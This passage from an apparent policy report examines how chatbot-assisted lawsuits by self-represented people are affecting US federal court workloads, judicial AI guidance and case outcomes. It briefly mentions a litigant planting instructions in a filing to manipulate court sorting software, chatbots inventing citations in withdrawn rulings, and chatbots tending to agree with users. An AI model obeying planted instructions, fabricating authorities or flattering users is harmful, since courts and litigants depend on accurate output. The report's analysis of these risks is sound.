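Hiring more staff attorneys is harder. The judiciary allocates pro se law clerks to districts by a 2017 formula that predates chatbots. In March 2026 the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) extended two temporary measures until a new formula takes effect. Districts don't have to dismiss clerks because filings have fallen, but a district with more clerks than the formula allows cannot replace one who leaves. The new formula was due in fiscal year 2028 and will now come in 2029 at the earliest.

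Hiring more staff attorneys would cost little by the judiciary's standards. If each of the 18,280 additional pro se cases in fiscal year 2025 took ten hours of a staff attorney's time, the courts would need about 100 more staff attorneys, each working 1,800 hours a year. Their salaries would total $18 million even at the top of the Wilmington pay range, about $180,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Judiciary Budget Request for FY2027* shows that the courts asked for $312 million more than in 2026 for salaries and expenses alone.

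### Magistrate judges and the consent rule

Magistrate judges are the most obvious source of more judicial time. Jaitley and colleagues counted 612 of them in 2025, almost as many as the 630 active district judges. Congress has to create each district judgeship, but the Judicial Conference decides how many magistrate judges the courts may have, within available funds. Between June and December 2025, the chair of the Conference's committee on magistrate judges approved filling 20 vacancies in 15 courts. Courts can also recall retired magistrate judges.

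Many courts assign some civil cases to a magistrate judge when they are filed. The clerk tells the parties that they may consent to have the magistrate judge decide the case. If everyone consents, 28 U.S.C. § 636(c) lets the magistrate judge hold the trial and enter final judgment, and any appeal goes directly to the court of appeals. If anyone declines, a district judge takes the case.

The consent rule exists because Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to judges with life tenure and protected pay, and magistrate judges have neither. The Supreme Court held in *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015) that parties can give up their right to an Article III judge if they do so knowingly and voluntarily. A self-represented person may need a plain explanation of the choice, and the court must not penalize her for refusing.

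Consent is hardest to get at the screening stage, where the courts most need help. In *Williams v. King* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a magistrate judge could not dismiss a complaint with only the plaintiff's consent, because the defendants, who had not yet received the complaint, were also parties. The Seventh Circuit reached the same conclusion that year in *Coleman v. Labor and Industry Review Commission*, though the Fifth Circuit had earlier accepted such a dismissal. In much of the country, a magistrate judge who finds a new complaint hopeless can therefore only recommend that a district judge dismiss it.

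A magistrate judge's recommendation can increase the total work. If the magistrate judge spends six hours on it and the plaintiff objects, which a chatbot can help do in a minute, the district judge may need three more hours to review the disputed parts. The parties usually have 14 days to object. Under *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), appeals courts may treat a failure to object as giving up the right to appeal, so someone who waits for the district judge's decision before responding may already have lost that right.

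Shah and Levy's proposal to route simple cases also depends on what counts as simple. They warn that their "simple" group is not a literal measure of legal complexity. It includes civil rights cases, and a claim that police used excessive force may need medical experts, video evidence and a jury. Judging each case by its own features would work better. A petition to make an immigration agency decide an overdue application has few disputed facts, so it suits a magistrate judge better than an excessive-force claim does.

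Some magistrate judges have little time to spare. In Colorado, Varholak predicts that civil filings will double to 7,000 in 2026, according to The Denver Focal. Courts can also borrow district and appeals judges from other parts of the country. From July to December 2025, 42 judges took 60 such assignments. Borrowing judges can help a court like Vermont's through a surge, but it does not increase the number of judges nationally.

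### Help that reduces the work

Courts can also save time by helping people file better papers. Many districts have self-help centers that explain procedure, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the judiciary's central support agency, publishes complaint forms for common types of cases. Before AI, 63% of the cases in Shah and Levy's simple group were of a type these forms cover, compared with none in the complex group.

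A court could turn a form into an online interview. The warehouse worker would enter when she requested Sundays off, who refused, the company's stated reason for firing her, and whether she had received her "right to sue" notice. If she hadn't, the program could show her where to get one before she paid the filing fee. The dates and names would appear in the finished complaint where the staff attorney expects them. The program needs no generative AI, so it cannot cite invented cases.

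The court can't tell a litigant which claim to bring, because it will later decide that claim. Independent clinics and volunteer lawyers can give that advice. One hour with a lawyer could save the court much more than an hour if the lawyer persuades someone that a $2,000 dispute over a deposit belongs in state court. There is little evidence on how much time such programs save. Levy found no clear effect on who won, but he didn't measure staff time, and his data end years before chatbots.

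### What the judiciary's AI guidance allows

Shah and Levy write that the Judicial Conference's interim guidance dates from 2024 and prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, but both claims appear to be wrong.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 21 October 2025. A task force that the office's director had set up earlier that year wrote the guidance, which went to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025. In 2024, the office had also sent courts information about the risks of AI, which may explain the earlier date.

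According to the letter, the guidance is meant to allow "use of and experimentation with AI tools". It consists of suggestions and recommendations:

- Judges should not delegate core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.
- They should be extremely cautious when using it on novel legal questions.
- Whoever uses AI should independently verify everything it produces, and remains accountable for the work.
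- Users should consider whether to disclose that they used AI, and to whom.
- Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

The letter mentions no ban on drafting. It is only a summary, but the senators had asked about two rulings that staff had prepared with AI, so the director would have had good reason to mention a ban if one existed. The guidance distinguishes between writing and deciding. A judge who has decided to deny a motion may ask AI to draft the order and then check the draft, but asking AI whether to deny the motion would go against the guidance.

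That weakens Shah and Levy's first proposal, since there appears to be no national ban to relax. The practical obstacles are access, training and individual judges' rules. As of March 2026, a Judicial Conference committee was still considering whether to switch on the generative AI features in the legal research products the judiciary buys, and the budget committee was looking at their long-term cost.

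### How judges use AI now

The best figures come from the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies.

| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of responding judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

About 62% of the judges who replied had used AI at least once. Because so few replied, the margin of error is about nine percentage points even if they were typical of all judges, and they may not have been. Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to reply and appeals judges the least likely, with only six responding. Judges with strong views about AI, for or against, may also have been more likely to reply.

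Legal research was the most common use of AI, reported by 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Judges used tools built for lawyers more than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. About a third allow or encourage the people in their offices to use AI, 20.4% formally forbid it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. Fewer than four in ten said court administrators had offered them training.

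Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after deciding the case himself. In Florida, magistrate judge Anthony Porcelli used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Other judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A procedural history is a sensible place to start because it recounts what has happened in the case so far, and anyone can check it against the docket.

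### Two withdrawn rulings

The two rulings that interested the Senate show the kinds of errors that get through when nobody checks. In the summer of 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other decisions. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programs. The order named parties who were not in the case and cited testimony that was not in the record.

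An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. The D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* reports that both judges said the drafts had skipped their offices' usual review. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Neals then banned AI from research and drafting in his office, while other judges argued for learning to use it well.

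Lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors in both rulings, within days in Wingate's case and after about three weeks in Neals's. A plaintiff without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that an order dismissing her case misquoted a precedent, and might not know that she could ask the judge to correct it. Judges who use AI in pro se cases therefore need to check its output more carefully than when both sides have lawyers. Their own errors would also be awkward because judges punish others for similar ones. Kendall, for example, fined Helen Allen $1,500 for two invented cases.

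### Sorting and summarizing pro se filings with AI

Drafting is only one way that AI could save judges time. Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, guidelines by five judges and a professor, also accept AI for summarizing pleadings and building timelines, provided that the judge makes the decisions. One of them is Allison Goddard, the magistrate judge who corrected the $700,000 demand. No federal court seems to have announced a system for sorting pro se complaints with AI, but one could work like this:

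1. The software converts the complaint and its attachments to searchable text, and sends handwriting it can't read to a person.
2. It lists the parties, dates, deadlines and requests, with a page number for each.
3. It searches the court's dockets for earlier suits by the same plaintiff and for complaints with nearly the same wording, and looks up every citation in a legal database.
4. It puts the case in a queue. A request to stop an eviction tomorrow goes to the front, and petitions built from one template go together.
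5. It writes a one-page summary of what the plaintiff says happened, and lists every claim that those facts might support, even if the complaint doesn't name it.
6. A staff attorney reads the complaint itself, corrects the summary and writes a recommendation.
7. A judge decides.

The fifth step could make the charitable reading of complaints more reliable. For example, the software could flag a complaint that is labeled as age discrimination but describes facts about religion, a mismatch that a tired reader might miss.

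A sorting error usually delays a case by a few days, because a person will still read the complaint. A bad summary is more dangerous. Suppose a 60-page complaint is mostly about parking and shift patterns, but on page 47 the worker quotes her supervisor saying he won't employ "church people". If the summary omits that line and the staff attorney reads nothing else, the court will dismiss a good claim. Nobody should therefore recommend a dismissal without reading the complaint, even though this reduces the time saved.

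Judges also have to decide whether an allegation is plausible or delusional, whether the plaintiff deserves another chance to amend, and whether to grant a fee waiver. Even the fee waiver requires judgment, because the statute sets no income limit and a judge has to weigh a person's rent, debts and dependents.

The software could fail in less visible ways too. It might rank polished complaints above muddled ones, which would favor people with better chatbots. A litigant could plant instructions in a filing, as the plaintiff in Connecticut did. A court can test for missed claims by having staff read a random sample of complaints without the summaries and comparing their findings with the software's. Even a low error rate would matter. If 40,000 people filed complaints in a year, one in ten had a valid claim and the software missed 5% of those, 200 people would depend on a human reader to notice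 their claims.

### National rules

In May 2026 the Administrative Office said it was gathering information on the rise in AI-assisted filings. No national measure aimed at the number of pro se lawsuits seems to have followed by early December. AI misuse was among the main topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders in September, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

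The proposal furthest along concerns electronic filing. Under the current civil rule, people without lawyers can file electronically only if a court order or local rule lets them. The Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026), published on 14 August, would change the rules on how people without lawyers file papers and deliver them to the other side. The public can comment until February 2027. The amendments then need approval from the rules committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, after which Congress has seven months to block them. They could not take effect before December 2028.

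The proposal was not a response to chatbots, since U.S. Courts' *Robert M. Miller (15-CV-JJ)* shows that the committees were still dealing in 2026 with a suggestion on the subject from 2015. Wider electronic filing would spare clerks a lot of scanning and give any sorting software cleaner text. It would also remove the cost of printing and postage, so a person like Sauve could send the court 50 papers as easily as one. Judges would need to keep the power to withdraw access from people who abuse it.

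The rules committees also have a proposal from Patricia Barksdale, a magistrate judge in Florida. In *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), she asked them in May to add a certification for litigants to Rule 11 because of generative AI, so that individual judges would have less reason to issue their own orders. Lawyers and litigants in Florida already face several such orders. A national rule would end the inconsistent instructions, but it would take years.

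The judiciary's main rulemaking project on AI concerns evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would set standards for AI output that serves as expert opinion. The evidence committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and it is now more than three years from taking effect, according to *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the committee was still reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. The rule would do little about pro se filings, since most of these suits end long before anyone presents evidence at trial.

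### More judges and fewer cases

In March 2025 the Judicial Conference asked Congress for 71 new district and appeals judgeships, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Conference News Releases*. It had asked for 79 in 2021. Congress passed a bill in 2024 that would have added 66 over about ten years, but President Biden vetoed it that December. As of March 2026, a new bill was pending in the House and senators were still negotiating their version (Federal Bar Association, 2026).

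If all 71 judges went to the district courts, the number of active district judges would rise by about 11%. That is close to the growth in non-prisoner civil filings, which were 14% higher in fiscal year 2025 than their average before AI. But the judiciary seeks judgeships for its busiest districts, while pro se filings have grown in nearly every state. The new judges would also arrive over many years, and filings are unlikely to stay at their current level in the meantime.

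Filling vacant judgeships requires no new law. In March 2026, 36 district judgeships were vacant, half as many as the judiciary wanted to add. The president had nominated candidates for only eight of the vacancies.

Congress could also reduce the number of cases that federal courts hear. The Judicial Conference wants to raise the minimum amount in dispute for suits between citizens of different states from $75,000 to $150,000. This would send some contract and injury cases to state courts, but it would not affect suits under federal statutes, where pro se filing has grown most. People who rely on a chatbot to value their claims might also demand more to meet the new minimum.

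Congress seems to have taken up only one AI bill for the courts in 2026, and it would not help with the caseload. The bill would create a 15-member task force to study AI speech technology in federal courts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*.

### A new court that relies on AI

Shah and Levy describe their third proposal in a single sentence, and much depends on how Congress would design the court. A court of life-tenured judges would satisfy Article III, but Congress would have to create the judgeships, which it has been slow to do. If the judges served fixed terms, as magistrate judges do, the court could hear only some kinds of cases without the parties' consent.

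The Supreme Court set that limit in *Northern Pipeline v. Marathon* (1982), when it ruled that bankruptcy judges, who lack life tenure, could not decide an ordinary contract claim. In *Stern v. Marshall* (2011) it applied the same principle to a claim for interference with an inheritance. Congress has more freedom with "public rights", a loosely defined category that includes many claims to government benefits. A new court could probably hear disputes over delayed immigration applications, with an appeal to a regular court. Letting it hear the warehouse worker's suit against a private employer would be much riskier. If she asks for damages, she and the employer also have a right to a jury.

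Consent would solve most of these problems, and one federal tribunal already relies on it. Since 2022 the Copyright Claims Board, part of the U.S. Copyright Office, has heard copyright disputes worth up to $30,000. Its procedure is simple enough for people without lawyers, and three officers decide the cases. The person sued has 60 days to opt out. If they do, the claimant can go to a regular court. Congress could set up a similar board for small consumer or employment claims and give its officers AI to organize the evidence and draft decisions.

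Letting AI make the decisions would be a much larger step. The constitutional cases assume human judges, so it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would treat an AI ruling, even with both sides' consent. A human would almost certainly have to be available to review it. If losing parties can use a chatbot to write an objection in one minute, most will object, and the new court will add a stage to each case without removing one.

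It would also be unfair to send people to an AI because they lack a lawyer. Under Shah and Levy's definition of simple cases, someone beaten by the police would be more likely to get an automated decision than a company in a patent dispute. A voluntary court would avoid this, and some plaintiffs might well prefer a decision in three weeks to one in two years. But defendants could opt out too, and an employer would have little reason to accept a quick, cheap hearing if it expected the worker to give up during a slow one.

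## What has happened to court workloads

The number of federal district judgeships has not changed since at least 2021, while lawsuits by people without lawyers have nearly doubled. By 2025, the courts had more to do in each case but were not taking longer to finish. Since then, a huge increase in immigration cases has made it hard to tell how lawsuits filed without a lawyer are affecting the courts.

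### More entries in each case

Shah and Levy counted docket entries to measure how much work a case creates. They had complete dockets for 54 of the 94 federal districts, and those 54 receive about 80% of non-prisoner pro se filings.

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because a case from 2019 has had years to accumulate docket entries, while one from November 2025 has had only weeks. Comparing only finished cases would make recent cases look too short. If half of all cases lasted six months and half lasted 18, the only cases from spring 2025 to finish by the end of that year would be the six-month ones. Shah and Levy therefore count only the entries from each case's first 180 days, and they leave out cases filed less than 180 days before their data end on 31 December 2025. That makes April to June 2025 the last complete quarter.

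Pro se cases filed in that quarter produced 158% more early entries per court than the average before AI. The average increase since late 2022 was lower, at 64%, because most of the growth came in 2025. That average understates the recent load, but the 158% figure is based on a single quarter.

An increase of 158% means 2.58 times as many entries. The average pro se case went from 16.9 entries to 23.3, or 1.38 times as many, so each court must also have received about 1.87 times as many pro se cases (2.58 / 1.38). The growth in the number of cases therefore contributed more to the increase than the extra activity in each one.

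| Early docket entries | Before AI | April–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Per pro se case, simple types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Per pro se case, complex types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Pro se entries per court, simple types | 802 | 2,234 | +179% |
| Pro se entries per court, complex types | 227 | 413 | +82% |

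Almost all the extra activity per case is in the types that Shah and Levy call simple, such as civil rights and employment. A suit like the warehouse worker's would now produce about eight more entries in its first six months than it would have before.

Activity also rose in cases with lawyers. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI to write more, which is plausible, but the increase means that self-representation can't explain the whole rise in pro se activity. If whatever affected lawyers' cases affected pro se cases equally, that would leave only about 12% of extra activity specific to people without lawyers.

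Cases with lawyers may even account for most of the increase in early entries. If the rates in the table held in every district for all of fiscal year 2025, these cases would have added about 1.1 million entries, going from 193,000 cases at 18.2 entries each before AI to about 206,000 at 22.5. Pro se cases would have added fewer than 600,000. Total early entries would have risen by about 43%, a large increase but far below 158%.

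Docket entries are a crude measure of work, though, because a change of address and a 112-page response to a motion each count as one. Entries in pro se cases probably take more of the court's time on average, because the court does some of the work a lawyer would do. Varholak, the chief magistrate judge in Colorado, says AI-assisted filings tend to be longer and that people now object to routine rulings that litigants used to accept, according to The Denver Focal. If he is right, counting entries understates the extra work.

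### Why cases take no longer

About the same share of pro se cases ends within 180 days of filing as before the pandemic. The share dipped during the pandemic and then recovered, and for cases filed in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 it is within the range from 2015 to 2019. Shah and Levy found much the same at 90 days and at one year, and for cases with lawyers. Because more pro se cases were filed, courts had to close more of them to keep the share steady, and the number closed within 180 days rose from about 2,000 per quarter to over 4,000 by mid-2025.

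The courts may have had some spare capacity. Pro se suits were a small part of their work, and total non-prisoner civil filings rose by only 14%. If a judge can dismiss most of the additional suits in a few pages, a doubling of pro se suits might add a few hours of work a week. But Shah and Levy have no data on judges' hours, so they can't say whether judges fit the extra work into their normal hours or worked evenings and weekends.

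Judges may also be ruling faster. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado's federal judges slash motions backlog to lowest in years* reports that the state's federal judges had only 37 civil motions awaiting a ruling for more than six months on 30 September 2025, down from 272 two years earlier, even though the court's filings were rising. The clerk did not answer questions about how the judges had reduced the backlog.

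Federal law requires a public list, twice a year, of motions that have been pending for more than six months, which gives judges a reason to rule before the deadline. The six months start 30 days after a motion is filed, so a judge has about seven months to rule. A judge who denied twenty chatbot-written motions within a month would keep them all off the list, no matter how many hours the work took or whether each motion got the thought it deserved.

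Litigants may be preparing their filings faster. If the warehouse worker needs two days to answer a motion instead of three weeks, her case can have more docket entries without lasting longer. Shah and Levy plan to test this by measuring the time between filings.

The simplest explanation is that the data end too soon. Most of the increase in docket activity came in 2025, and the one-year comparison includes no cases filed that year. The 180-day measure mainly captures suits that end early, often in a dismissal, and is of little use for studying those that survive. Civil cases that reached trial in the year to March 2026 took a median of 35 months to get there. At that pace, a suit filed in spring 2025 would go to trial in early 2028, so a court can keep up with dismissals for a long time before its trial calendar fills up.

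Shah has predicted that courts that can't manage the increase "will basically have to grind to a halt" (quoted by Dupré in *MIT Expert Warns Courts “Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt”*), but his own study found no slowdown.

### The immigration petitions

U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) shows 554,550 pending civil and criminal cases on 31 March 2026, up 13% in a year. Civil filings rose from about 271,000 to 339,892.

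Much of that increase has little to do with people using chatbots to sue. In 2025 the federal government began detaining many more immigrants, and their lawyers responded with petitions for habeas corpus, which ask a judge to decide whether a person's detention is lawful. Immigrants filed 31,357 of these petitions in six months (Nepyork, *31,357 Immigrants File Habeas Petitions to Challenge ICE Detention Over Six Months*). If the six months are October 2025 to March 2026, as they seem to be, these petitions make up nearly half of the annual increase in civil filings. TRAC (2026), a research group that tracks federal court records, found petitions in 82 of 90 districts in that period and describes major campaigns by immigrant rights attorneys to file them. Immigrants filed about 86 times as many petitions in March 2026 as a year earlier, according to TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026).

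Detention petitions can distort almost any measure of the courts' workload. The median civil case that ended in the year to March 2026 had lasted 6.9 months, the shortest median in the six years that U.S. Courts lists. Judges have to decide these petitions quickly, so thousands of them would pull the median down even if every other lawsuit took longer. The year before, the median was 23.9 months, probably because courts closed many old cases. The number of civil cases more than three years old had just fallen by half.

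Quick cases have less effect on the lists of overdue matters. According to U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 1* (2026), the number of civil cases pending for more than three years fell by 1.5% between September 2025 and March 2026, while the number of motions pending for more than six months rose by 2.7%, to 9,593. The number of those motions before magistrate judges rose by 9.9%, but that was only 48 more motions nationwide. These changes are too small to show a crisis, but it is too early to rule one out because no case filed in fiscal year 2025 can be three years old before October 2027.

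Judges report delays but mostly blame habeas petitions from immigration detainees. The Law Reporters' *Immigration Detention Cases Overwhelm US Courts as Habeas Petitions Continue to Surge* (2026) summarizes a June Bloomberg Law report in which judges said the petitions were delaying other civil cases and forcing courts to hire staff. A pro se plaintiff may therefore wait longer for a ruling because of petitions unrelated to her case or to AI.

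The docket counts from 2025 are largely unaffected by this problem because they cover cases filed before July 2025, when there were still few of these petitions. Anyone extending the counts into 2026 will have to exclude the petitions, since Shah and Levy's list of case types includes them.

### Minnesota and Colorado

The staff attorney in Minnesota saw non-prisoner filings grow by about 50% from March 2025, but the number of cases was modest. Shah and Levy's figures imply about 423 non-prisoner pro se suits there in fiscal year 2025. That is between two and three more a week than in the busiest year before AI. A court can absorb that increase if the cases are short, but the extra work falls largely on the few people who screen them, and one plaintiff like Sauve can file 50 extra papers.

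*The secret habeas files* (2026), from the Minnesota think tank American Experiment, counts nearly 1,300 detention petitions in the first months of 2026, about three times the number of pro se suits in all of fiscal year 2025. At the peak, during a surge in immigration enforcement, lawyers and detainees filed more than one an hour for weeks. On 25 March the Eighth Circuit accepted the government's reading of the law on mandatory detention. The enforcement surge also ended, and filings dropped to about two a day.

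Varholak predicts 7,000 civil filings in Colorado in 2026, up from an average of 3,500 a year in his first eight years there. His own docket has grown from 252 cases when he started in 2016 to 534. Kim reports that Varholak's colleague Maritza Braswell has also noticed more pro se filings and links them partly to AI because she recognizes its style.

Yet most of the predicted doubling must come from immigration. Varholak put the detention petitions at about 100 a week, a rate that would account for the additional 3,500 cases in 35 weeks. Colorado had only about 620 non-prisoner pro se suits in fiscal year 2025, some 200 more than in its busiest year before AI. Even if that number doubled in 2026, the added suits would make up less than a fifth of the increase he expects.

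The official figures for Colorado run to 30 June 2026, so they miss the autumn.

| Colorado, year to 30 June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil filings | about 3,830 | 5,077 |
| All cases closed | 4,052 | 4,519 |
| All cases pending at year's end | 4,165 | 5,144 |
| Median length of a civil case | 7.4 months | 7.9 months |
| Weighted filings per judgeship | 669 | 754 |

These numbers come from the June edition of U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The court closed 12% more cases than the year before, but new cases arrived faster than it closed them, so the number pending grew by 24%. Of the 5,077 civil filings, 1,669 were prisoner petitions, a category that appears to include the detention petitions. If so, the court cannot have received 100 detention petitions a week for the whole year, and the second half of 2026 would have to be very busy for Varholak's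 forecast to come true.

The last row of the table weights filings by how much of a judge's time each type of case normally takes. By that measure, the load per judgeship rose by 13%, about half as fast as the raw number of filings. But the weights are averages for each type of case, so they would not include the extra work when a civil rights suit takes twice the usual time because the plaintiff files twice as many motions.

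Varholak said Colorado's magistrate judges also received detention petitions for a time, but the court took them off those cases because waiting for the parties' consent delayed rulings that had to come quickly. District judges now handle the petitions and routinely refer motions in pro se cases to the magistrate judges, which he said leaves them "all equally crushed."

His figures don't show how much of this is due to chatbots. They compare 2016 with 2026, and the docket could have grown for other reasons in the six years before ChatGPT. Still, his description helps explain how a few hundred more suits could overload some judges while barely changing the court's totals. Colorado's median civil case lasted only two weeks longer than the year before, but that figure doesn't measure how long a magistrate judge needs to deal with a stack of objections.

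The petitions could soon take more work as well. According to Varholak, the U.S. Attorney's Office, which represents the government, has mostly not defended the detentions. The office had also agreed with the court on simpler deadlines for these cases, but the Denver Focal's *Federal Prosecutor's Office Ends Habeas Corpus Agreement With Colorado Court* (2026) reports that it ended the agreement for cases filed after 12 October 2026. Petitions can also lead to disputes about what the government did. *Federal judge takes no action against ICE in Colorado* (Karlik, 2026) describes a September hearing on a pattern of alleged lawbreaking by the immigration agency, at which the judge was told that it resulted from mistakes.

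### Whether the judges' measures have reduced the load

No published data seem to show that AI certificates, fines, filing limits or closer screening have reduced the courts' work. Colorado's list of overdue motions did shrink, but it was shortest in September 2025, two months before Judge Wang's certificate requirement took effect, so the judges must have shortened it some other way.

Filings are changing so fast that comparing one court before and after a new measure would be misleading. If the Minnesota court had introduced a page limit in late March 2026, the limit might have seemed to work, because total filings fell sharply in April. But the appeals ruling and the end of the enforcement surge caused that drop. In most other courts, pro se filings have been rising, so a useful measure could seem to have failed.

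A court could test the measure by applying it to only some of its cases. Its staff attorneys could read every odd-numbered pro se complaint within a week, including those from plaintiffs who paid the filing fee, and handle the even-numbered ones as before. Both groups would exclude detention petitions. Case numbers are unrelated to merit, so the two groups should be alike at the start. After a year, the court could compare how long the cases in each group lasted and how many hours judges and staff spent on them.

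Recording the hours courts spend is tedious, but counting docket entries alone could give the wrong answer about whether early screening saves work. Screening adds an order to the docket, and perhaps an amended complaint. It saves work if it spares the court a motion to dismiss, a response, a reply and a long ruling, but adds work if the plaintiff objects to the order and the defendant files the motion anyway.

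The court would also need to check how many of the dismissed suits later came back through an amended complaint or an appeal, and reread a sample of the rest. Otherwise, it could appear to save time simply by throwing out good claims. A court like Minnesota's, with only about 420 non-prisoner pro se suits a year, could detect only a large effect, so several courts would have to run the same trial together. Measures that must cover a whole district, such as a local rule, could start on different dates in different courts, with the courts still waiting serving as a comparison group.

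## What has happened to litigants and their opponents

Chatbots have probably helped more people file federal lawsuits, but there is little sign that they improve anyone's chances in court. Joshua Levy, a co-author of the main study, says in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented person to win. Most civil cases end without a recorded winner, though, so wins alone are a poor measure of what people get from suing.

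### How the cases end

Shah and Levy sorted the pro se cases that ended within 180 days of filing by outcome.

| Outcome | Share before AI | Share since |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Judgment against the self-represented party | 19% | 13% |
| Judgment for the self-represented party | under 1% | under 1% |

The mix of outcomes looks fairly stable, but the number of cases has doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900 by spring 2025, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. So even with a flat success rate, more people can get something from suing, in this case through some 2,000 more settlements a year. There were also two or three additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

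The figures do not include settlement amounts. An employer might pay the warehouse worker six months' wages because her evidence is strong, or $2,000 because a motion to dismiss would cost more.

Some of the additional settlements may also come from Vermont, which received about 250 pro se cases a quarter in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them about immigration delays. If the database counts a case as settled when both sides agree to dismiss it, Vermont could account for as much as half of the increase. Shah and Levy report that excluding Vermont does not qualitatively change any of their results, but they do not report its settlements separately. Those settlements would be real gains, because an immigrant who has waited two years for a decision gets what he sued for when the agency makes one.

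The stable mix of outcomes could hide worse results for plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from about 18% of Shah and Levy's pro se cases to 9%. People who cannot afford a lawyer often lose when sued, sometimes because they never respond. A smaller share of such defendants would lower the share of judgments against self-represented people even if plaintiffs did no better than before.

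### Why complaints with AI text do worse

Cohen-Sasson compared AI-flagged complaints with unflagged ones. His sample was recent complaints that plaintiffs had written without a court form, in civil rights cases and cases under other federal statutes.

| Outcome of finished cases | AI-flagged complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
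| Plaintiff won, among judgments with a recorded winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The win rates in the last row are too imprecise to be useful. Only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a judgment with a recorded winner, so 6.4% is three wins. A fourth win would have raised the rate to 8.5%, slightly above the rate for the other complaints. These win rates are far above Shah and Levy's "under 1%" because they exclude dismissals and settlements.

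The gap in dismissals is compatible with the nearly flat rate that Shah and Levy found. Only 406 of the 2,317 finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared had AI-flagged complaints. The two groups together had a dismissal rate of about 55%, just over one percentage point above the rate for complaints without an AI flag. A study of all pro se cases over time could easily miss a difference that small. Shah and Levy also included every type of non-prisoner case and complaints on court forms, where AI-written text is less common.

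The true gap may be smaller than 7.5 points, because AI-flagged complaints are newer on average. A recent case counts as finished only if it ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissed, so AI-flagged complaints would seem to do worse even if AI made no difference. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending but, unlike Shah and Levy, he does not give every case the same amount of time to finish.

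If the rest of the gap is real, one reason may be that chatbots supply citations more readily than facts. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that weak claims now face fewer obstacles. Writing a complaint used to take so much work that many people gave up, and a lawyer might have warned them that they had no case. A chatbot removes most of the work and tends to agree with its user. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could do so by having lawyers rate the facts behind a sample of complaints without seeing how well the complaints were written.

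### Who the AI-assisted plaintiffs are

Most plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints appear to be newcomers. About 79% were first-time filers, compared with 70% of the other plaintiffs. But "first-time" means only that the name was new to Cohen-Sasson's sample, which begins in fiscal year 2018 and covers just two groups of cases. Someone whose only earlier suit was over a contract, or was filed in 2015, would count as new. Both percentages are probably too high, but the gap between them may be too small, because AI-flagged complaints are more recent and there was more time for an earlier suit by the same person to enter the sample.

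They do not seem especially poor, since they were about as likely as the other plaintiffs to have a fee waiver. A slightly higher share of them had women's names (19.7% compared with 15.0%), but this result is borderline and relies on software that guesses gender from names.

AI-flagged complaints were most common in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Oklahoma, where they made up a third of recent free-form complaints. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, they made up 14.9%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI use in lawsuits had simply spread outward from Silicon Valley.

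### Gains and losses in individual cases

Amr Abouelmagd's Supreme Court win in his custody dispute is the most prominent success for an AI-assisted litigant. Bloomberg Law reports that he relied on friends and court clerks as well as ChatGPT, and calls Justice Sotomayor's order an indirect validation of the chatbot. The order is weak evidence of ChatGPT's value, because the Supreme Court routinely denies long-shot emergency requests like the one in his case, and his ex-wife had no lawyer either. Still, he stayed in the case all the way to the Supreme Court without paying for a lawyer.

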